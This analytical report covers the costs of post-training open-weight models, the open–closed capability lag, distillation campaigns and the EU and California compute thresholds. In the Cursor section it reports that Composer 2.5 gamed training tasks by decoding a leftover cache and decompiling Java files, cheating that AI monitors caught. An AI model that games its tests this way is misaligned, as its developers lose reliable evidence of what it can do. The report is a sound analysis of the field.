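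Cursor has good reasons for preferring such tasks, but the benchmark also suits its model. Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same tools and software it used for the test, which were unfamiliar to K2.5. Scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing in several programming languages, show how much this can matter. K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's setup but 73.0% in Moonshot's own report. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, which is 8.6 points above the first score but only 0.7 above the second. Cursor's own technical report describes the two models as similar on this test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives clearer evidence of improvement, since Composer 2 scored 61.7% and the two scores reported for K2.5 are 47.3% and 50.8%.

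Composer 2.5 came closer to the closed models of its day. Cursor compares it with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1, harder tasks | 52.2% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |

Cursor used about 1.9 times as much added compute for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and scores rose by 6 to 11 points. Cursor also changed its methods and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so the extra compute can't explain all of the gain. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came third on an outside coding-agent index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But it trails GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. As with SWE-2 on Terminal-Bench 4, one hard test shows a gap that the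 other tests don't show.

According to the technical report, both the average score and the best score from several attempts kept rising during Composer 2's training. This is evidence that reinforcement learning does more than make existing abilities more reliable on realistic coding tasks. It isn't conclusive, because in the study by Yue and colleagues the base models sometimes needed dozens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the trained ones, and a comparison with fewer attempts could miss that.

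#### What Cursor had besides the weights

Cursor ran the GPUs for Composer 2's training in three regions and the ordinary computers for its sandboxes in four. Its platform can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in one cluster and start more than 500 a second. Cursor also ran a separate copy of its product's servers so that the model could practise with the real tools. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the model's attempts. Cursor's access to K2.5 through Fireworks was part of an authorised commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026), so even the use of open weights involved a business deal.

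Some very small engineering problems could have wrecked the run. Cursor found that using a fast approximate form of division in its low-precision arithmetic made training diverge after about a hundred steps, while exact division didn't. A newcomer can now learn this from the report instead of by losing a run, as it would have had to in 2025.

Training on long tasks also needed a more precise signal than one score per attempt. In Cursor's example, a model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of correct calls, so the final score barely reflects the mistake. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded the model's next-token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. In this form of distillation, the teacher is the same model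 with the hint added, so Cursor didn't need a stronger model.

Scoring became harder as the model improved. In one type of synthetic task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rewrite it and pass the original tests. Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache in one program and decoded it to recover part of the deleted code. In another task, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out. Cursor caught these tricks with AI monitors; without them, it would have paid to train the model to cheat better.

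Cursor has since moved towards doing its own pretraining. Robinson announced the intention in March 2026, while admitting the use of K2.5 in the same post. By the time it released Composer 2.5, Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If Composer 2.5 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model would take 3.8 × 10²⁶, nearly four times Anthropic's limit.

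Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint model in July. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX had renamed Cursor's product by December.

This doesn't prove that post-training on open weights had reached its limit. Cursor may have thought it had, and the Composer 2 report mentions that K2.5 is probably smaller than closed models of comparable ability. But SpaceX also had an enormous number of chips to offer, and an American software company has commercial reasons not to depend on a Chinese supplier. Pretraining also didn't immediately put Cursor ahead of other outsiders. On the four tests that Cognition published, Grok 4.6, another joint model, scored below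 SWE-2 every time and roughly level with an unmodified Kimi K3.

### DaisyRose-27B and other small budgets

An outsider with much less money can still improve a small open-weight model. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes an 18-day run on 144 H200s (H100s with more memory) that started from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. RadixArk reports that the run used 63,000 GPU-hours. That comes to about $126,000 at $2 per GPU-hour or $189,000 at $3, and the higher rate may be more realistic for H200s.

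RadixArk's main result was raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.1 from 5.6% to 12.0%, which still leaves it failing about seven tasks in eight. Gains on the other six benchmarks ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 points. The original model already scored 89.2% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science on which o1 had scored 77%, so it must have been post-trained before RadixArk started. DaisyRose, like SWE-2, is therefore a second round of post-training on a model that another developer had already post-trained.

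RadixArk's training raised the score on DeepSWE 1.1, which Cognition also used, from 42.2% to 46.2%. K3 scored 68.5% without further training. Even allowing for differences in how the two companies ran the test, a developer who can afford to run K3 would do better to download it than to copy RadixArk's training. DaisyRose makes sense for people who need a small model.

The run was efficient partly because RadixArk specializes in training software. Of the 144 chips, 128 generated attempts and 16 trained the model on them. The system processed about 16,800 tokens per second, or 26 billion over 18 days. With the open-source trainer, the same chips processed about 8,300 tokens per second, so the run would have taken twice as long and cost about $250,000. RadixArk has published its reinforcement learning framework, Miles, but the faster part ran on an internal system, so an outsider with the same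 weights and tasks would still pay more.

The $126,000 also leaves out most of the project. RadixArk ran about 944,000 sandboxes between mid-September and mid-November, a period more than three times as long as the final run. It worked with another company, Eigent AI, to make thousands of candidate tasks, and they kept about 1,200. The two companies ran the original model on each task and redesigned the task to bring out a particular mistake. They then adjusted the difficulty until the model succeeded often enough to learn, and read its attempts to make sure it couldn't pass by cheating.

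RadixArk doesn't say what this work cost. If each task had cost the $10,000 that SemiAnalysis reports for a high-quality software engineering task, the set would have cost $12 million, almost a hundred times as much as the compute. Even at $500 a task, the set would have cost more than the compute. RadixArk used each task heavily, training on about 22 million tokens per task, whereas Cursor had enough tasks that it never trained on the same one twice.

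OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project, tries to make such tasks and data available to everyone. For its first release, in December 2025, the team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on about 15,000 recorded agent sessions and then used reinforcement learning on about 700 tasks. The model went from solving none of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to solving about 5%, still far below Composer 2's 61.7%. Like s1, it was trained on another model's output, so part of its ability came from that other model. The project's main value for a newcomer is probably its public data.

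### How many months behind?

Most published measures put the best open-weight models roughly three to seven months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

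A lag of this kind depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. Lags on release day are easier to compare. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, and they show no steady trend.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic's unreleased model from August 2026 suggests that this happens. The gap to the leading companies' private models is therefore longer than 93 days, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

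An index also averages over many tests, whereas a single test can make an outsider seem to have caught up when it still trails on others. SWE-2 came out nine days after Fable 5.1 and scored within a point of it on FrontierCode but less than half as high on Terminal-Bench 4.

Cybersecurity tests give longer lags. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two analyses used different tests and models, so the higher October estimate doesn't mean the gap had widened. Barry's estimate also came before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

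| Measure | Date | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | Best available at the time | 4 months on average |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
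| Artificial Analysis's general index | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in ability. Epoch AI found that an average lag of four months in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models improve faster, a four-month lag will represent a larger gap. Cybersecurity lags are also based on particular hacking tests, which give little indication of how much an attacker could achieve with a model in practice.

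Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers know what the benchmarks contain and can train for similar tasks. A comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* points to METR's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Kimi K2 that length was 58 minutes, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. This is a single evaluation of one model and is now a year old, but it suggests a longer lag than the general indexes do.

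SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about open weights. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and compare models on the benchmarks that mattered in each. They find that in each new era, open-weight models have taken half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model. They also think that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

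Across three eras, the time to catch up can have halved only twice, which is weak evidence of a trend. Matching the first closed model of an era is also easier than matching the latest one. An open-weight developer might match the first reasoning model twice as fast as it matched the first chatbot and still be just as far behind the newest release, because the leading developer has kept improving its models.

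All the models that lead these rankings come from companies that do their own pretraining. Ergo comes from one of the richest companies in the world, yet it trails the frontier by about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro does. So an outsider can't infer from the lag how far post-training alone would get them, or which stage holds the followers back. Moonshot may have become very good at both stages, or it may have learned a lot from closed models' outputs through distillation, and a newcomer starting from a downloaded model would need to know which.

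## Does releasing a strong base model remove the main barrier?

A released base model gives most developers something they could never have afforded to make. But it no longer saves them most of the cost of reaching the frontier. What it does save depends mainly on how much post-training they still have to do and on what they could already download:

saving = cost of reaching an ability from the best model already public − cost of reaching it from the new release

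### Four views of what holds newcomers back

A common argument is that pretraining is the main barrier, and Amodei came close to making it in January 2025. Costs have changed since then, but good evidence still supports this view. The same reinforcement learning achieves more on a stronger base model, as Shen and colleagues found with chess, and OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026. Developers who download a base model also avoid the risk of a failed pretraining run.

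Lambert puts the barrier in post-training, and a free base model supplies none of the funding, commitment, practice environments, systems or expertise he describes. In his November 2026 talk, he says the resource problem is solvable but takes a lot of funding and commitment. In his newsletter and podcast, *Interconnects*, Lambert (2026) traces many recent gains to practice environments that resemble the tests. He doubts that every open-model company has the reinforcement learning systems to keep up in several fields at once. He also thinks the expertise needed for evaluation and post-training may limit how many ordinary companies adopt open models.

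Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that total compute matters most. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower can close such a gap only with methods that help it more than they help the leader. Few methods do, because researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions, and leaders read followers' papers too. By that test, a released base model is unusually useful, since the leader already has one. But it replaces only one large training run, and the follower still has to do its own experiments with a tenth of the leader's compute.

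According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised Lambert's mid-2026 predictions, he was surprised that the leaders' extra compute had not widened their margin over open models. This observation fits poorly with the view that compute is the main barrier.

Finally, some people think that withholding weights is futile because no barrier lasts. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August doesn't go that far, but it warns that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas. The best argument for futility is that others have copied past breakthroughs quickly. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release, and that several companies followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months. However, seven months is a long time at the current pace of AI.

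### Bare bases and finished models

A company can publish a base model, a finished model, or both. Someone who downloads only the base model gets a pretrained model and still has to do the post-training. Lambert lists the post-training steps for Z.ai's GLM-5 as supervised fine-tuning, then separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour. A finished model has already been through both stages, so people can use it the day they download it.

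Most of the important releases of 2026 were finished models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Amazon's Ergo. Marin and the Allen Institute publish their base models as well, with the data and code, and Arcee and Xiaomi have also released base checkpoints. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the base of a current frontier model, so nobody has yet tested whether releasing one would remove the main barrier to replication.

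Releasing the weights of a finished model gives other developers more than the results of its post-training, because they can also use it as a teacher for their own models. Anyone with the weights can calculate the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs, whereas customers of a closed model usually get only text.

Models described as "open" also come with different terms. Amazon's licence for Ergo requires a share of revenue and compliance with an acceptable-use policy. Lambert describes Nvidia's and Thinking Machines' licences as much more open, and his co-host Florian Brand says developers are moving towards revenue-based licences. Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro to itself for about two weeks before publishing the weights. A hobbyist can ignore most of these restrictions, but a company planning a product has to include the licence in its costs.

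### How much of the bill a free base covers

If r is the ratio of post-training cost to pretraining cost, a free base saves this share of the two stages' combined cost:

share saved = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

Suppose a leading company released a base model as large as Nesov guesses Claude Opus 4.x to be. Pretraining it would have taken 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $122 million at V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour. The table applies the ratios of four real models to this base model.

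| Model that supplies the ratio | Post-training ÷ pretraining | Cost of post-training the free base | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% | $6.5 million | 95% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | About 19% | $23 million | 84% |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | $122 million | 50% |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | $695 million | 15% |

The familiar argument was nearly right about R1 but is mostly wrong about Composer 2.5. The bottom two rows are less certain than the top two because Grok 4's ratio comes from a launch chart and Composer's includes some continued pretraining. The ratios reflect what developers chose to spend, which may be more or less than a given base needs, and they exclude most experiments and the cost of tasks.

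### A developer with $1 million

Without a base model to download, a developer with $1 million could buy 500,000 GPU-hours, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at V3's efficiency. That is 18% of the compute used to pretrain V3, or half of what Marin's 32-billion-parameter model took. Spending it all on one pretraining run would leave nothing for trial runs or post-training. If the developer spent a fifth of the money on the final run, roughly the share MiniMax spent, the result would be a model about the size of Marin's Snowball.

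The developer doesn't face that situation today, because Kimi K3 is already public. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the run would have cost about $31 million at the same rates. The developer gets that for nothing, along with Moonshot's post-training, and might divide its money like this:

- $500,000 for 1,000 tasks at $500 each.
- $250,000 for trial runs and evaluation.
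- $250,000 for a final run of about 930,000 attempts, each 100,000 tokens long.

This is a serious project, comparable in scale to RadixArk's DaisyRose. It could make K3 noticeably better at one kind of work.

If the $122 million base model were also released, the same $250,000 would buy only about 215,000 attempts, because the model uses 450 billion parameters per token, against K3's 104 billion. K3's own training used 51 million sandboxes. If each hosted one attempt, the developer could afford less than half a percent as many, starting from a model that can't yet follow instructions. Even at R1's modest ratio of post-training to pretraining cost, post-training this base would cost $6.5 million. For most purposes, a developer who relied on reinforcement learning alone would do better to stay with K3.

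It would be cheaper for the developer to have K3 write answers and fine-tune the new base on them. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. On the usual assumptions, generating 4 billion tokens with K3 would cost about $7,000, and training the larger base on them about $18,000. Using ten times as much data would cost about $250,000 in total.

The resulting model might combine much of K3's behaviour with a stronger base model's knowledge. It would probably not match a closed model on long agent tasks, since Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, thinks reasoning across many environments typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the model itself. But if somebody else has published a finished model to learn from, a base model released without post-training is more valuable to a small developer than you would expect from the cost of post-training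 it.

### A company with $1 billion

A company with $1 billion to spend on research compute could pay for the $122 million pretraining run, but it is less clear whether it could also afford the research around it. If it spent the same share of its research compute on final runs as OpenAI did in 2024, it would have $96 million for them, which wouldn't cover even the pretraining. If it spent the same share as MiniMax, it would have $226 million, leaving $104 million for post-training.

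After the release, the company can spend all of that money on post-training. Its post-training budget could then be 0.8 to 1.9 times the base model's pretraining cost, which is around Grok 4's ratio but well below Composer 2.5's. In the better case, the release roughly doubles what the company can spend on post-training. The company also avoids experiments on pretraining data and architecture, which may save it more than avoiding the pretraining run.

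Time may matter as much as money. The pretraining would occupy 25,000 chips for more than three months, and the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on the index that Raschka used in December 2026. Epoch AI similarly argues that a follower that learns a leader's method on release day still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving.

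The company also avoids the risk of paying for pretraining and ending up with a weaker model. In a November 2026 podcast quoted by Lambert, Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk asked why nobody had simply spent a few billion dollars on a better open model than Kimi or DeepSeek. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis answered, "It's not money, it's talent, man." He said Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had all spent more than the Chinese companies and had still regularly fallen behind them. A company with money but no proven pretraining team therefore gains more than $122 million from a free base model. If Patel is right, though, it will also have trouble hiring a good post-training team.

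A frontier base model released without post-training is therefore worth most to companies that are already rich, because they can afford to do the post-training themselves. Small developers get more help from a model that has already been post-trained. The familiar argument treats the two kinds of release as roughly equivalent, but the difference is important for anyone deciding what to publish.

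### Dependence on new releases

A company that keeps using the same downloaded base model falls behind as others release better ones. Cognition had to repeat its reinforcement learning when it moved to K3. Companies that build on open weights depend on others to keep publishing new models, and few organisations can.

Those organisations also change their minds. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024, but Meta later backed away from it and then planned to "eventually" open versions of its next models. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek. Alibaba showed signs of moving towards closed releases early in 2026, but that summer it announced that its next big Qwen model would be open, as Lambert and Brand discussed in their quarterly review.

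The American supply of open models is fragile for other reasons. Amazon shut its AGI laboratory in July 2026, then surprised nearly everyone with Ergo in December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the most powerful supporter of open models in the United States until he resigned in November. Lambert expects much of the funding Huang had provided to end. Nvidia has announced its next large open model, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027.

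The usual business case for open models is that a company gives away one product to sell more of another, as Nvidia might do to sell chips. Lambert objects that no company has ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make. The problem begins at much lower costs. In late November, Lambert was still unsure who would pay for the next generations of open models.

Politics could interrupt the supply of strong open models sooner than a lack of money would. In June 2026, Patel said that start-ups were turning to their own pretraining because they feared bans on Chinese models. Lambert thinks a single cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could be enough to cause a ban. A ban would do little to stop criminals who already have the model files, but it would hurt companies like Cursor, whose Composer 2.5 was trained from a Moonshot model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly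 building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes other prominent American developers in the same position as Cursor.

China could also restrict the supply of open models. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft's fairly lenient treatment of open releases fits a July speech in which Xi Jinping committed China to openness as a strategy. But the government could still refuse a licence, and a future Kimi might then come out late or only as a paid service.

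### How much do followers owe to distillation?

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute equals about 20 months of growth, yet most measures put the best open-weight models only three to seven months behind. Better engineering, published methods or training aimed at the benchmarks may explain the difference. American companies say that distillation from their own models accounts for much of it. If they are right, free weights alone don't explain the followers' success, and a newcomer with the weights but no access to a closed model probably wouldn't do as well.

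Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of the three, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its share. The table assumes the same number of tokens per exchange for the other two companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens (estimate) | Main targets |
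|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 26 billion | Agents, coding, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 100 billion | Coding agents, tool use |

These amounts make the accusation a much more plausible explanation of MiniMax's progress than of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's billion tokens is a quarter of what it took to distil R1, though Anthropic may not have found everything. Fine-tuning a model the size of M1 on all of MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would take only about 23,000 GPU-hours, or $46,000.

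The companies wanted more than answers to imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score responses against rubrics, which made Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning, and that distillers also use frontier models to write tens of thousands of training tasks. Besides compute, tasks and graders are a newcomer's largest post-training costs. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

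Anthropic concluded that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, which look less effective if China is catching up unaided. OpenAI made a similar accusation in September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of a campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

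#### Replies and estimates

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and told the Americans they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete promises.

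Most outside observers take a position between these. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that distillation partly explains China's rapid progress. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) accepts that distillation is a real problem but credits Chinese laboratories with fundamental capability of their own. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and a near-frontier one, so it could account for only a small part of a Chinese model's ability but much of its lead over American open models.

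Lambert is more sceptical. In an Interconnects reply to Anthropic's February post, he called the benefits of distillation "very jagged", meaning large for some abilities and small for others. He discussed the question again with Denain in September, in the podcast episode *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*.

The most useful estimate is Epoch AI's weak guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, the distilled models matched models with several times more pretraining compute on a science test, and models with at least hundreds of times more on a mathematics test. Such different results suggest that neither test is a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size across many benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation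 was only part of its recipe.

That guess would explain much of the short lag. If distillation were equivalent to having four times the compute, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, or about eight months at Anthropic's rate of growth. The lag is usually shorter than that, so other advantages must also contribute. The calculation is crude because it treats compute as the only thing that improves models over time.

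Distillation also has limits. Smaller students retain less of the teacher's ability. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, and that leading companies could keep their strongest models private. Followers would then have no teacher until the companies sold access.

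#### A test in progress

Closed developers have recently made distillation much harder, so the next Chinese models may help settle the dispute. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that technology could deal with the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026). Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026).

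The defences concentrate on the model's full reasoning, which teaches a student model more than a summary does. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Anthropic found that a student trained on the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI got a similar result for coding and defensive security. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

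If distillation explains most of the small lag, the lag should grow in 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence either way, because Moonshot launched it within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Lambert expected the next big Chinese releases, such as GLM 6 or Kimi 3.5, about two or three months after late October. Washington tightened China's access to chips in November, so a longer lag could come from less distillation or from fewer chips. A lag that stayed short would be more informative, because it would count against both explanations.

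tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese companies have built at home from what they derive from the United States, including distillation, smuggled chips and purchased training environments. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A follower that learns from the leader's outputs would have less to learn from and might slow down too, whereas one with its own methods would catch up.

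Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, writes that if the claims about distillation hold, open models largely depend on the closed companies' spending. A developer waiting for the next free model would then depend on those companies as well as on the model's publisher. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, so a newcomer who keeps to those terms can't simply repeat what MiniMax is accused of doing. It can learn from a finished open-weight model instead, but that model is already some months behind the closed ones.

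### Deciding whether to release

A company considering releasing a base model should count only what the release would save others compared with using models that are already public. Publishing a base like DeepSeek-V3's today would save other developers almost nothing, because they can download K3.1 Pro. Publishing a frontier base would save a well-funded company at least $122 million in the example, but only until somebody publishes an equally good one. Such a release would therefore mainly let others start earlier, perhaps by several months.

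Withholding weights can delay others, which is the best answer to the claim that it is futile. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Lambert thinks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached the same threshold, with public weights, about five months later. By that estimate, withholding Mythos's weights gave software companies about five months to look for vulnerabilities and fix them. Lambert doubts that those months mattered much. He argued in October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start, with more security incidents but no sudden disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that month, he largely stood by this, though he admitted he was nervous about it.

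The publisher also can't take the weights back if post-training them becomes cheaper. Post-training the $122 million base at Olmo 3.1's ratio would cost $23 million now, far more than the developer with $1 million can afford. If better methods and cheaper chips cut that cost by a factor of three each year, which is only an assumption, the same developer could afford it in just under three years. By then a better base may well be free. If none is, a release that looked safe because few people could afford to finish the model will have become riskier.

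## Which stage do laws and proposed limits count?

EU and California compute rules count post-training as well as pretraining. They add up the FLOP used to train a model and impose extra duties above a fixed total. Their main weakness is that they weight every FLOP equally, although early reinforcement learning added far more ability per FLOP than pretraining did. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

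Governments wrote the compute rules when a model's ability depended mostly on the size of its pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Caputo (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025) pointed out that governments were still relying on this assumption while companies turned to reasoning. Caputo also saw growing evidence that gains from pretraining were stalling, which looks less likely now that OpenAI's base models are improving quickly. Either way, the laws have a problem because post-training now adds a lot of ability too.

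### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that its model isn't among the most capable despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced ones.

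The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability but the most suitable one at present, partly because it combines the number of parameters and training examples in a single figure. This reasoning fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the usefulness of a token depends heavily on the task and the scoring. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

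Under the guidelines, an outsider who modifies someone else's model is presumed to become the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Regulators still decide case by case whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Even above the one-third threshold, the outsider has to document only its own changes and new training data.

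The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that any further training by that developer counts as part of the same model, however much compute it uses. That compute still adds to the cumulative total, so a company can cross 10²⁵ FLOP through reinforcement learning alone.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have additional duties.

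SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third test. It defines a frontier developer by how much computing power a person has used or intends to use, so someone who downloads a model probably doesn't have to count the FLOP its original developer used. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to such a test. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have let a new state body set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned versions of the models it covered.

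### How much reinforcement learning crosses each line?

Suppose an outsider downloads the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, and adds only reinforcement learning. The table uses the same cost assumptions as before and assumes each attempt is a million tokens long.

| Rule | Compute to add | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: outsider becomes provider of a new model | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.7 million | $3.5 million |
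| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 23 million | $22 million |
| California: outsider becomes a frontier developer | 10²⁶ FLOP | 340 million | $320 million |

The figure for systemic risk assumes that DeepSeek's compute counts towards the cumulative total, as the word "cumulative" suggests. If California also counted the base model's compute, it would make little difference for a base as small as V3, but much more for the hypothetical $122 million base model, which took 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider starting from that model would then reach California's threshold with $87 million of reinforcement learning instead of $320 million.

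The one-third test would not have covered the best-known example of low-compute post-training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used at most about 6 × 10²² FLOP, an eighteenth of the test's threshold. An outsider who had applied the same training to V3's base model could have turned it into a strong reasoning model without counting as its provider, unless the Commission judged the change significant anyway.

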